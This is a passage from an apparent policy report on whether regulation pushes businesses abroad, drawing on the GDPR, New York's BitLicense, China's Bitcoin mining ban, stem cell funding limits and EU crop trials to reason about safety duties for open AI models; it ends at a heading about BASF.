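Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used deals from 2014 to 2019 to study which investors had pulled back in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* In the June 2025 version of the paper, US investors led fewer European deals and invested 13.15% less money. The declines among EU investors were smaller and not statistically significant. Deals with both US and EU investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because US investors joined deals that EU investors led.

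The paper's authors and method have since changed. In the current version, which has the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compare industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the US. This design is better at isolating the GDPR's effect because a slump that hit every European industry equally would cancel out. The estimates from all four versions look similar, but they measure different things.

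| Version | What fell | Compared with | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | Weekly deals in EU start-ups | US start-ups | 17.6% |
| Journal article of 2021, cited by Silicon Continent | Monthly deals in EU start-ups | US start-ups | 26.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, June 2025 | Monthly EU deals led by US investors | US start-ups | 20.6% |
| Jin and colleagues, current version | Funding rounds with US investors and no EU investor, in data-heavy European industries | Less data-heavy industries, and the US | 19.2% |

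The current version of the paper still reports that American investors became less willing to fund European start-ups alone or to lead the funding, and that the distance between lead investors and the start-ups they backed shrank. Its abstract no longer mentions the fall in the total amount invested or the rise in joint deals, so those results deserve less weight. So does an estimated loss of $1.6 billion a year in American investment, which comes from *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the June version. That summary also notes that the American pullback eased over time.

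These studies found that money moved abroad. Jia and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that promising European start-ups might eventually follow it, but this was not one of their findings.

### How much of Europe's gap the GDPR explains

Silicon Continent argues from studies like these that the GDPR is doing more harm than good to European technology. Bradford, as Abiri reports, thinks it too simple to blame Europe's innovation gap on the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. She calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one and attributes most of the gap to three other causes, which a government could fix without changing data protection: European start-ups find it harder to raise large sums, founders whose companies fail can face the consequences for years, and Europe does less than the US to attract skilled workers from abroad.

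Jia and colleagues give background figures that support Bradford's argument about capital. Over the past decade, venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the US. Since 2013, the US has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. Both periods start years before GDPR enforcement began.

Bradford's explanation accounts for the size of the gap better than the GDPR does, but not for the change that the investment studies measured. Europe did not rewrite its bankruptcy or immigration laws in May 2018, and comparing trends before and after that date removes any gap that already existed. Europe may therefore have lagged mainly for Bradford's reasons and still have lost some American investment to the GDPR. Shallow capital markets would have made that loss harder on start-ups, which had fewer local investors to turn to.

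### A larger share of a smaller market

Websites use tools from outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors and play video. Many of these tools collect personal data, so using them adds legal risk under the GDPR. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, browsing each site as if from France. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than big ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

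Across all categories, vendor use and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. In advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, the changes partly lasted. Vendor use first fell by 24% and was still 6% below its old level at the end of the year. Concentration first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher.

This rebound is difficult to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so even after returning to the old level they may have had fewer than they would have had without the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues could not estimate the difference because they lacked a clean control group. Website owners also faced little risk of punishment at first. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said in a survey that they lacked sufficient staff, money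 or technical resources. With stricter enforcement, the changes might have lasted longer.

Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites, including many less popular ones, from May 2017 to November 2018. The less popular websites cut their use of vendors the most. Google lost business too, but proportionally less than its competitors, so its share rose in important markets such as advertising and analytics. The data end six months after enforcement began, so they cannot show whether Google kept its gains. Google was already dominant. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) cites an analysis of 1.5 billion web pages from before the GDPR, in which Google's trackers were present in 82% of web traffic.

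According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the economists Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR lowered technology companies' profits by about 2.1% without lowering their sales, and that smaller companies bore a disproportionate share of the decline.

### Who actually moved

*Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* examines the charts of top-performing apps on Apple's App Store over 26 months from 2017 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, apps from publishers headquartered outside the EU took a larger share of the places in EU countries' charts, as would be expected if the law handicapped European developers.

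The foreign publishers must also follow the law when they serve Europeans, so they were not escaping it. The study considers three explanations. Compliance might have made European apps worse or driven European publishers out of the market, or the law might have reassured Europeans that foreign apps were safe to use.

The evidence fits the first two explanations poorly. European apps did not lose ground outside the EU, as they should have if their quality had dropped. Native apps that stayed in the European market lost ground there, though they should have gained if rival European publishers were quitting. The third explanation fits better, since foreign apps gained most among free apps, in data-heavy categories and in the countries most sensitive about privacy. It is still an inference, because chart positions do not show why people chose an app. Charts also cover only the most successful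 apps, so they show little about the small publishers most likely to quit. Whatever the reason, foreign developers could win more of the European market without any European developer moving.

Some American news publishers withdrew from the European market, but they had no European business to relocate. When enforcement began, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked readers in Europe. Both earned most of their money from Americans, so losing those readers cost them little. The block also stopped the sites from collecting data on Europeans, which protected privacy at least as well as compliance would have.

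Facebook came closer to relocation. Users outside the US and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have applied to them. In April 2018 the company confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its US terms. It kept its Irish headquarters. Facebook thus escaped the place-based part of the GDPR for these users by changing a contract, while the market-based part still protected users in Europe. The stricter law may have left the users who were moved with less legal protection than before, since they lost their claim on Irish regulators.

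Peukert and colleagues, however, found that websites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU also cut their use of vendors, although the GDPR did not apply to them. Users of those sites therefore gained some privacy.

### What people gained in privacy

The GDPR was meant to protect privacy, so its economic harm alone is not enough to judge whether it was worthwhile. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards. Weighted by use, the share fell from 57% to 47% among new apps and from 75% to 71% among all apps. Part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. They estimated that the GDPR caused a drop of 6.5 percentage points, or 2.3 after allowing for the existing trend.

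On the web, Peukert and colleagues found that the use of third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies recognise a visitor, fell and stayed lower throughout the six months they observed. Vendors' privacy policies also became more informative about how they collected and shared data. Many websites complied only in part. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that sites loaded cookies before visitors agreed to them, and that most consent notices made refusing harder than accepting.

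*Before and after GDPR* (2021), which Kollnig co-wrote, found even less improvement in mobile apps. In the UK version of the Google Play Store, the average app contained about as many third-party trackers as before the GDPR, and 15% of apps still contained more than ten. This does not contradict what Janßen and colleagues found about requests for sensitive permissions, because an app can stop asking for someone's location and still send other data to advertisers through trackers.

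*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable US firms and processed 15% less, as if data had become 22% more expensive. This is a loss for firms that wanted the data, but the GDPR was meant to make firms hold less personal data, and storing less data leaves less that can leak. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes that compliance costs give companies something to lobby against because they appear in company accounts, while privacy gains do not appear in anyone's accounts.

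None of this research estimates a value for privacy to compare with the estimated 32% loss to app users. Janßen and colleagues describe their figure as an estimate of costs for policymakers to balance against other goals. The measured gains are real but modest, probably because enforcement was weak.

### From apps to open models

The GDPR is most useful as evidence on the second premise, that developers can escape a duty by moving. Facebook avoided the GDPR only for its users outside Europe, and a government could close that gap by basing a duty for open models on where a model is available, not where the developer has signed its contracts. Such a duty is more likely to discourage newcomers, or to keep some models out of Europe, than to make established developers relocate.

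The dispute over Google Play also shows why counting open models before and after a rule could mislead. If Hugging Face deleted abandoned models in the month a duty took effect, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of the duty. Even if the duty did cause the loss of many little-used models, that might change almost nothing. One capable model that a start-up never trained could matter far more, but it would not appear in any download site's records.

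The size of the GDPR's effects is a less reliable guide to what AI safety rules would do. The law raised developers' costs and also reduced what they could earn. Advertising brought in just over two thirds of all app revenue, and 38% of the German developers who relied on it reported lower income under the GDPR. A duty to file documents about a model or to test it for dangerous abilities does not limit how the developer makes money afterwards. A filing duty would therefore probably discourage fewer developers than the GDPR did. The effect of a testing duty is harder to predict, because a long delay before release could cost a developer more than the GDPR's paperwork cost an app maker.

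Enforcement would also differ. The GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a company with few European customers can still face a large one. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than those with a large share. The threat of such fines would influence Meta or Amazon if they released an open model, but it would matter much less to a foreign laboratory with little revenue or property in Europe.

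The GDPR studies also offer almost no evidence on whether replacements are more hazardous than the products they replace. A foreign app that replaces a European one in Europe has to obey the same privacy law, so it need not be more dangerous. With open models, the replacement might come from a developer that faces no comparable duty in practice.

Leaving the European market also protects Europeans far less when the product is an open model. An American newspaper that blocks European readers can no longer track them, but if a developer keeps an open model off its European download page, an attacker on another continent can still use the model against Europeans.

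## Financial technology: licences, trading and the move of Bitcoin mining

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are digital money whose ownership records are kept on a shared network of computers instead of at a bank. The industry is a good place to study whether regulation drives mobile businesses abroad, because much of it can move easily. An exchange, where people buy and sell coins, is largely software, and the machines that earn new coins can travel in shipping containers.

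Regulation has affected cryptocurrency firms, trading and mining differently. When New York began licensing cryptocurrency firms in 2015, many stopped serving New Yorkers, but few appear to have moved. New rules had little measurable effect on which countries' exchanges people used. But when China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, machines began leaving the country within months.

### New York's BitLicense

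New York introduced its licence, the BitLicense, in June 2015, after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed and lost about $560 million of its customers' bitcoins. A firm must get the licence before it transmits, stores, exchanges or issues cryptocurrency for other people, although most firms already operating in New York could continue while they waited for a decision. Baker McKenzie's *The New York BitLicense in Brief* (2018) lists the state's requirements for a licence, including enough capital and protections against fraud, money laundering and hacking. Shops that accept Bitcoin and people who invest their own money are exempt.

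Whether the rule applies depends mainly on where a company's customers are. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, it also covers offshore companies that serve people in New York. An exchange that moved from Manhattan to New Jersey would still need the licence unless it gave up its New York customers.

The application fee was $5,000, but the paperwork cost far more. Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016) reports that an application could run to 500 pages and include executives' fingerprints. The exchange Coinsetter put its costs at nearly $50,000, and its rival Bitstamp at about $100,000 (Roberts, *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*, 2015). Critics also objected that firms needed new approval for every new service.

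The licensing process then stalled. The head of New York's Department of Financial Services left soon after the rules took effect, and so did some of the staff who understood them. By October 2016 the department had issued two BitLicenses and denied four applications. Applicants had withdrawn another four, and 15 were still pending. Two more companies had received trust charters, an alternative under which the department regulates them more like banks.

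The first two licences went to the payments company Circle and a subsidiary of Ripple, according to CoinDesk's *Mga Tatanggap ng BitLicense* (2020). Coinbase, already a leading American exchange, received the third in January 2017, 17 months after the application deadline. Only one more licence was granted that year. CoinDesk counts 25 approved companies in all, six of them trust companies.

### Who left and who only cut off New Yorkers

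Roberts names ten companies that left New York when the deadline passed in August 2015, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex. Bitcoin blogs called it a mass exodus. An eleventh company, ShapeShift, had stopped serving New Yorkers within days of the rules coming out. Roberts reports that some firms with offices in the state physically moved, but others only stopped serving customers there. Kraken had its headquarters in San Francisco and ShapeShift was based in Switzerland, so neither had a New York headquarters to move, and this report classes both departures as exit rather than relocation.

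Kraken said it left New York because the licence cost more than its business there was worth. Most of the best-funded companies, including Coinbase and Circle, decided the licence was worth the cost and stayed. By October 2016 a lawyer who advised the industry had counted at least 15 firms that were avoiding New York, while about 25 had applied for a BitLicense. The share that stayed was probably much larger when measured by business rather than by number of firms.

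Lists of departures can also be wrong. Roberts's article originally listed Xapo, which stored bitcoins for customers, among the companies that had left, but was later corrected. Xapo received a BitLicense in June 2018.

Coin Center's *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation* argued at the time that the departures showed the rule might be holding back the innovation it was meant to encourage. Coin Center campaigns for digital currencies, but its concern was reasonable. A start-up with little money would find a $50,000 application harder to afford than Coinbase would, and waiting a year or more for an answer may hurt it more than the fee.

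Some of the lost business probably went to places with lighter rules. The same lawyer told clients to concentrate on states such as California, where new regulation seemed unlikely. However, Washington State had licensed seven cryptocurrency companies since 2013 under its existing money transfer law. Firms were willing to apply for licences when the process was faster and more familiar, so New York's delays may have driven some of them away as much as its standards did.

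New York still has a licensed crypto industry. Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) reports that the state licensed MoonPay and Bullish in 2025, then Strike and Galaxy Digital in the first half of 2026. The trading firm B2C2 followed in November, according to PYMNTS's *B2C2 Secures New York BitLicense to Unlock Crypto Trading for Banks* (2026). Circle, the first licensee, added a trust charter in July. In early 2026 the regulator also ordered three unlicensed platforms to stop serving New Yorkers and imposed penalties of $100,000 to $500,000.

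The law firm A&O Shearman, which wrote the Chambers guide's New York chapter, compares the BitLicense to a Michelin star, but it advises companies on regulation and so has an interest in the licence seeming valuable. A simpler explanation for why companies now want the licence is that the market has grown enough to justify even an expensive one. All the world's bitcoins were worth about $10.7 billion in October 2016 and more than $1 trillion by late 2024. An AI developer might similarly skip a small market at first and comply with its rules once the market has enough customers.

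### Funding for New York's start-ups

No controlled study appears to have measured how many firms left New York because of the BitLicense. The closest study, *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024), compared the funding of cryptocurrency firms based in New York with that of similar firms in other states, over roughly two years on each side of the rule's introduction. It matched firms on characteristics such as age, line of business and the chief executive's education. The sample contained 152 firms.

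Judging by the comparison, New York's firms raised about $1.1 million more on average than they would have without the licence, so it does not appear to have ruined the state as a base. The gain was largest for young firms and for software companies, which have few physical assets to offer as security. Foreign investors and those new to cryptocurrency also invested more. Aquilina and colleagues infer that the rule made it easier for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones.

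The researchers ran two checks on whether New York was becoming more attractive for other reasons. They repeated the comparison with California in New York's place, and compared New York's cryptocurrency firms with other financial technology firms in the state. Both checks supported their conclusion.

This evidence is still open to doubt. Controlling for differences between firms makes the average gain statistically insignificant, although the extra gain for young firms remains significant. The data also end in mid-2017, when New York had issued only three BitLicenses, so investors can't have been relying on the licence itself to pick out good start-ups. Preparing an application may have made firms keep better records, or investors may have liked having clear rules. The control group is also imperfect, because a Texan exchange with customers in New York needed the same licence.

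The study has even less evidence on relocation. Aquilina and colleagues looked for young firms moving into New York after the rule but found very little data. In one set of securities filings, only 2.5% of all American firms changed location during the period, so firms seem to rarely move their headquarters for any reason.

They also created an index of cryptocurrency regulation in each state. More regulation was associated with more venture capital in states with large financial sectors, but not elsewhere. Wyoming passed many cryptocurrency laws to attract the industry, but investment there had no sustained rise. This fits Bradford's view that access to capital matters more to start-ups than how strict the rules are.

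The United Kingdom tried a more supportive approach with its regulatory sandbox, in which the Financial Conduct Authority lets selected firms test new products under supervision. Aquilina and colleagues cite earlier research, which Cornelli co-wrote, showing that firms admitted to the sandbox raised about $700,000 more than comparable firms. Investors may have treated admission as a mark of quality, but the regulator may also have selected firms for promise that the researchers' data did not capture. The firms also volunteered for supervision, so the result is weak evidence about mandatory regulation.

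The European Union now licenses cryptocurrency firms across its whole market under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. The transitional period ended on July 1, 2026, and since then any firm serving EU clients without authorisation has been breaking the law. Five months after that deadline, it is too early to judge how many firms the regulation has driven out, or whether the remaining firms have grown at their expense.

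### Did traders move?

Customers might leave more quickly than companies. Opening an account with a foreign exchange seems much easier than moving an office, so people who dislike a new rule could trade abroad instead.

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, found almost no sign that regulation moved cryptocurrency trading into or out of a jurisdiction. They collected dozens of major regulatory actions in China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, including new licensing schemes, court decisions and penalties for money laundering. They then checked whether trading in Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, was unusually high or low on exchanges in the affected place. Hundreds of versions of the analysis produced nearly the same result.

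The two professors concluded that capital flight should not be a main concern for regulators. They reasoned that trading is one of the easiest activities to move, so if it stays, activities that are harder to move should stay too.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, Feinstein and Werbach's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, shows their estimates for 23 American regulatory actions. The margins of error all extend past zero in both directions, most of them far past it. Trading volumes vary so much from day to day that a sizeable outflow could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results make it unlikely that regulation routinely causes large, obvious departures.

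Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, seem to contradict them. They found that prices, transaction volumes and user numbers respond substantially to news about regulation. News of general bans, or of governments treating cryptocurrencies as securities, had the most negative effects. News that a government planned a legal framework designed for cryptocurrencies coincided with strong gains.

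On prices, both pairs of researchers can be right, because Auer and Claessens examined the worldwide market, while Feinstein and Werbach mainly examined where trading took place. If an American court decision makes Bitcoin less attractive to everyone, for example, its price may fall on every exchange in the world while American exchanges keep the same share of trading.

Feinstein and Werbach also tested global trading volume and found no effect, whereas Auer and Claessens report that volumes respond. The wide margins of error may explain the difference, since Feinstein and Werbach could have missed an effect. The two teams also used different lists of events, and a list with more outright bans would probably produce stronger reactions.

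Auer and Claessens also concluded that cryptocurrency markets depend on banks and are divided by national borders. Dufouleur (2026), in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*, explains that customers can usually trade only in their local currency, partly because an exchange requires a bank account in the country where they register. European residents, for example, cannot buy Bitcoin on platforms in the United Arab Emirates. Traders are therefore less free to switch countries than Feinstein and Werbach assumed, and some may have stayed only because leaving was difficult.

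Dufouleur studied laws that had taken effect, comparing Bitcoin's local price in 22 countries with its price in US dollars. More regulation was associated with smaller gaps between the two prices. Rules that made markets more transparent narrowed the gaps, while partial bans, most of which stopped banks from dealing in cryptocurrency, widened them. These effects appeared over the long term but not the short term, so a study of trading around announcements could miss them. However, Dufouleur did not measure relocation. A small price gap shows that two markets are closely connected, but firms or traders could still have left either one.

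The trading results are therefore poor evidence about users of open models. A trader needs a bank account that a foreign exchange will accept, but anyone can download a foreign model without one, so users could switch to foreign models much faster than traders switched exchanges.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners around the world run computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles. The first miner to solve one adds a new batch of transactions to Bitcoin's records and receives new bitcoins. By some estimates, mining uses about as much electricity as the Netherlands, so miners settle where power is cheap.

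Bitcoin pays miners the same wherever they are. A miner who left China for Texas lost no customers, unlike an exchange that left New York. China's ban applied only to mining within China, so miners could escape it completely by moving their machines.

China's central government announced its crackdown on Bitcoin mining on May 21, 2021. Within a month, Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, which together had hosted about 90% of Chinese mining, had ordered miners to shut down.

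China's share of Bitcoin mining was falling before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that it fell from 75.5% of the world total in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. These are estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, based on the internet addresses of machines that connect to four large mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power. Anyone who compared 2019 with late 2021 would attribute the whole decline to the ban, although almost two-fifths of it happened earlier.

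The ban caused a sudden fall in declared Chinese mining, to practically zero by that summer, according to the Cambridge data in Rauchs (2021), *Geographic shift*. The computing power used for mining worldwide dropped by 38% in June, then began to recover. By early October it was on course to regain all or nearly all of the loss soon.

Much of the jump in other countries' shares came from China's mining dropping out of the total. If China's 46% had disappeared and nobody else had added a machine, every other country's share would have nearly doubled.

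| Country | Share in April 2021 | Share if Chinese machines had simply stopped | Actual share in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.0% |

By August, the United States and Kazakhstan had gained somewhat more than their existing machines would explain, and Russia slightly less. The data cover less than half of the world's mining, and some miners disguise their location. Cambridge attributes more than 9% of the August total to Ireland and Germany, but suspects that most of this came from miners elsewhere routing their connections through those countries.

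Trade records give better evidence that machines moved. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026), a study from the National University of Singapore, compares shipments of mining equipment with those of similar electronics. After the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose 30% relative to the similar electronics, and most of the increase went to the United States. There, it went mainly to states that already had large mining operations, such as Texas and Georgia.

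Some mining later returned to China in violation of the total ban, but it stayed well below its old level. Electricity use fell in three of the four main provinces but not in Sichuan. George and colleagues suggest that miners there may have hidden by drawing power directly from small dams, and that officials were slower to enforce the ban.

### How much pollution moved with the machines

China said it wanted to cut carbon emissions, so the ban is a rare chance to measure leakage. Early research suggested that the move had made Bitcoin dirtier. Alex de Vries and colleagues combined Cambridge's map of mining with each location's mix of power sources (described in Tully, 2022, *Bitcoin mining crackdown led to a 17% rise in carbon emissions*). They estimated that the electricity used for mining produced an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August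 2021.

Miners had lost access to cheap hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and the share of renewable energy in mining fell from 42% to 25%. Coal's share also fell, from 39% to 30%, but a larger share of that coal was burned in Kazakhstan, where it produced about 50% more carbon than coal in China.

These figures measure how dirty each unit of electricity was, not how much electricity miners used. They also rest on the assumption that a miner next to a dam runs on clean power. George and colleagues challenge this with evidence from Yunnan, which gets over 80% of its electricity from renewable sources. When mining stopped there, fossil-fuel generation fell, and the province could send its spare hydropower elsewhere. Chinese mining had therefore been dirtier than the local mix of power stations suggested, which makes the move look less harmful.

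George and colleagues estimated the ban's overall effect by comparing places with and without much mining, before and after the ban. They used data from 31 Chinese provinces and 48 American states up to July 2023. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 gigawatt-hours in each of the five main American mining states. The American increase offset 31% of the Chinese reduction in electricity use and 37% of the reduction in fossil-fuel generation. Old coal plants supplied much of the extra American power.

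These results fit the break-even formula from earlier in this report, with the 31% as the displacement rate. Since the ban left almost no legal mining in China, replacement mining would have had to be more than three times as polluting as the mining it replaced to cancel the benefit. By these estimates, it used about 1.2 times as much fossil-fuel power per unit of electricity. The ban pushed some pollution abroad, but total pollution fell.

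The 31% estimate is uncertain. George and colleagues also estimated the Chinese and American effects separately, and dividing the American estimate by the Chinese one gives leakage of about 44% for electricity and 54% for fossil-fuel generation, which would still leave roughly half of the benefit. The 31% also excludes Kazakhstan, though they found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States.

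Only a third of the electricity use moved, yet worldwide computing power was heading for an almost complete recovery within months. This is probably partly because mining was growing anyway. Some of the machines that miners switched on that autumn would have started up without the ban, so they did not replace Chinese ones. Newer machines also do more computing with the same electricity.

Miners outside China also had a special reason to expand, because Bitcoin pays out roughly the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. When the Chinese machines stopped, the remaining miners earned more. When a developer cancels an open model, there is no fixed payout for its rivals to share. They may attract the users it would have had, but a rival that gives its model away may gain little from them.

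### Mining machines and AI training clusters

George and colleagues compare mining with AI because both depend on large amounts of computing and cheap, steady electricity. Most mining machines contain chips that can do little except mine, so when China banned mining, their owners had to move them, sell them or leave them idle. Many mining sites are also made up of containers that a lorry can carry away. AI data centres are harder to move because their owners invest more in cooling and fast connections. AI chips can also do other work, so the owner of an idle cluster has less reason to ship it abroad.

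Owners of the general type of chip used in AI development can quickly find other work for it, as Ethereum's miners did. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method that needs no mining, and computing power on rival currencies jumped at once. Miners could make this change without moving their machines abroad, and George and colleagues estimate that it cancelled roughly 30% of the reduction in mining. They call the figure approximate because the currencies use different puzzles.

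Bitcoin mining data may understate how easily AI developers can move a training run abroad, because they can rent computers there. But a training run also needs skilled staff, data and thousands of chips working closely together.

China also banned mining outright, so miners who stayed could not continue legally, whereas an AI developer required to file documents can do so and keep working. The ban is therefore better evidence about prohibitions, or about approval requirements so slow that they work like prohibitions, than about lighter rules.

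How an open-model developer earns its money could matter as much as how easily it can move. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers resembles Kraken in 2015, while one that earns nothing in the regulated market is more like a Bitcoin miner. To predict how developers will respond, a government should therefore find out how much each one earns in its market, as well as where they keep their staff and computers.

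## Biotechnology: stem cells, modified crops and medical devices

Biotechnology is closer to AI than cryptocurrency is in one respect, because people often wanted rules for it out of fear that the research or its products were dangerous or wrong. Scientists and companies repeatedly warned that strict rules would drive them to other countries. Some did leave, but their responses depended on whether a government had limited research funding, frozen approvals for new crops or required outside assessments of medical devices.

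### America's limit on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. Obtaining them normally destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing cell lines, which are colonies that scientists keep growing, each from one embryo's cells. Bush said more than sixty lines would qualify, but Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, counted only 21 five years later. Companies, charities and states could still pay for work on new lines.

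Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American research then fell 35–40% below the level it would otherwise have reached. They counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 influential papers published before the decision. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also had its breakthrough in 1998 but was not affected by Bush's decision. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that American scientists were losing ground to foreigners in every new field.

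The shortfall was temporary. It averaged 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists kept the donor-funded work physically separate from federally funded research. Other scientists worked with foreign colleagues. The number of papers co-written by American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

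*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. The researchers counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared each country's share with its share of two other fields.

| Where authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
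| Countries with permissive policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a count that runs to 2010 mostly reflects the years after American research had recovered. The comparison with other stem cells is also doubtful, because a scientist who lost funding for embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal ones. Furman and colleagues avoided relying on it for that reason.

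The bottom row of the table is more relevant to relocation. In restrictive countries such as Germany, Japan and France, law or custom discouraged the research itself, and their share of it was less than half their share of the other two fields. Losing federal money seems to have reduced the United States' share much less than legal restrictions reduced the share of these countries, though some of them might have done little of this research anyway.

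Permissive countries such as Singapore and Israel gained. Each produced 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1% of those in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues also cite Dominique McMahon's interviews in China, India and Brazil, in which several people said American reluctance had made it strategic to enter the field. The relocation argument predicts this kind of displacement, which did not require any American scientist to move.

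### What scientists said they would do

Levine surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists in 2005 and 1,029 other biomedical researchers in early 2006. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. After Levine adjusted for age, tenure and other differences, stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more inclined to leave, by about one point on a ten-point scale.

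Researchers could leave an institution without leaving the country. New Jersey committed state money to stem cell research in June 2004. California promised $3 billion that November, and Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland followed with smaller sums. Levine also found that policy was rarely the main consideration. When asked what would matter most in a move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15% chose state funding.

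Few stem cell scientists seem to have moved abroad. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* summarises a study in which stem cell scientists had received more job offers than other researchers, but too few foreign ones to support a firm conclusion. Publication records show a brief rise in moves abroad in 2003, but it was not statistically significant. Permissive rules did affect where scientists wanted to work, according to *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, but China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

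The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California at San Francisco for the United Kingdom in 2001. He decided to leave before Bush announced his decision, citing the political uncertainty that threatened his research, though newspapers linked his departure to Bush's decision.

These results are hard to apply to AI because a funding limit differs from a safety duty. A funding limit withdraws a subsidy, so anyone who finds other money can carry on at home. Harvard could replace federal grants with donations, but an AI developer could not use donations to avoid a compulsory test. However, federal grants paid for most basic biomedical research at American universities, and losing them probably hurt a laboratory more than filing documents would hurt a large AI company. Another difference is that Bush's objection was moral. Research that moved to Singapore was not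 more dangerous there in any sense that these studies measured, so they cannot help to estimate relative hazard.

### The collapse of Europe's crop trials

Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops comes closer to safety regulation. Before selling such a crop, a developer must test it outdoors to check how it grows and whether it threatens health or the environment. In the European Union, the developer must first notify the authorities of the country where the trial will take place. Because this rule is place-based, a company can avoid it by running the trial outside the EU. But selling the harvest in the EU requires a separate approval, wherever the crop grew.

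In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops for sale. In June 1999, ministers from several countries agreed to block approvals until a stricter law was in place. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found that notifications of new trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. They attributed the fall to the moratorium and public hostility. Trials in the United States kept increasing over the same period. The EU and US figures are not directly comparable, because American developers had to notify every year while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average, but that difference is too small to explain the opposite trends.

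Many European projects on modified plants never went beyond the laboratory. About 11% of European laboratory projects on modified plants aimed to produce medicines or other health-related compounds, yet developers notified authorities of only 16 field trials of such plants during the decade. The United States issued 198 permits for such trials between 1991 and mid-2002. These counts do not show whether the European projects moved to the United States or ended.

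*The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reports that notifications fell by another 89% over the eight years to 2018, to about ten a year. By then the EU had approved modified crops 99 times for food and 100 times for animal feed, but only three times for cultivation. A company that gave up on growing modified crops in Europe could therefore still grow them in the Americas and sell the harvest to Europeans.

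There is some direct evidence of relocation. French law does not forbid field trials of modified crops, but France has had none since 2013. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) reports that French researchers and companies had to move their trials to places such as the United Kingdom and Argentina, but does not say how many did. It attributes the end of German trials in 2017 to the government's political opposition and says that regulation played no part.

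### BASF's move to North Carolina

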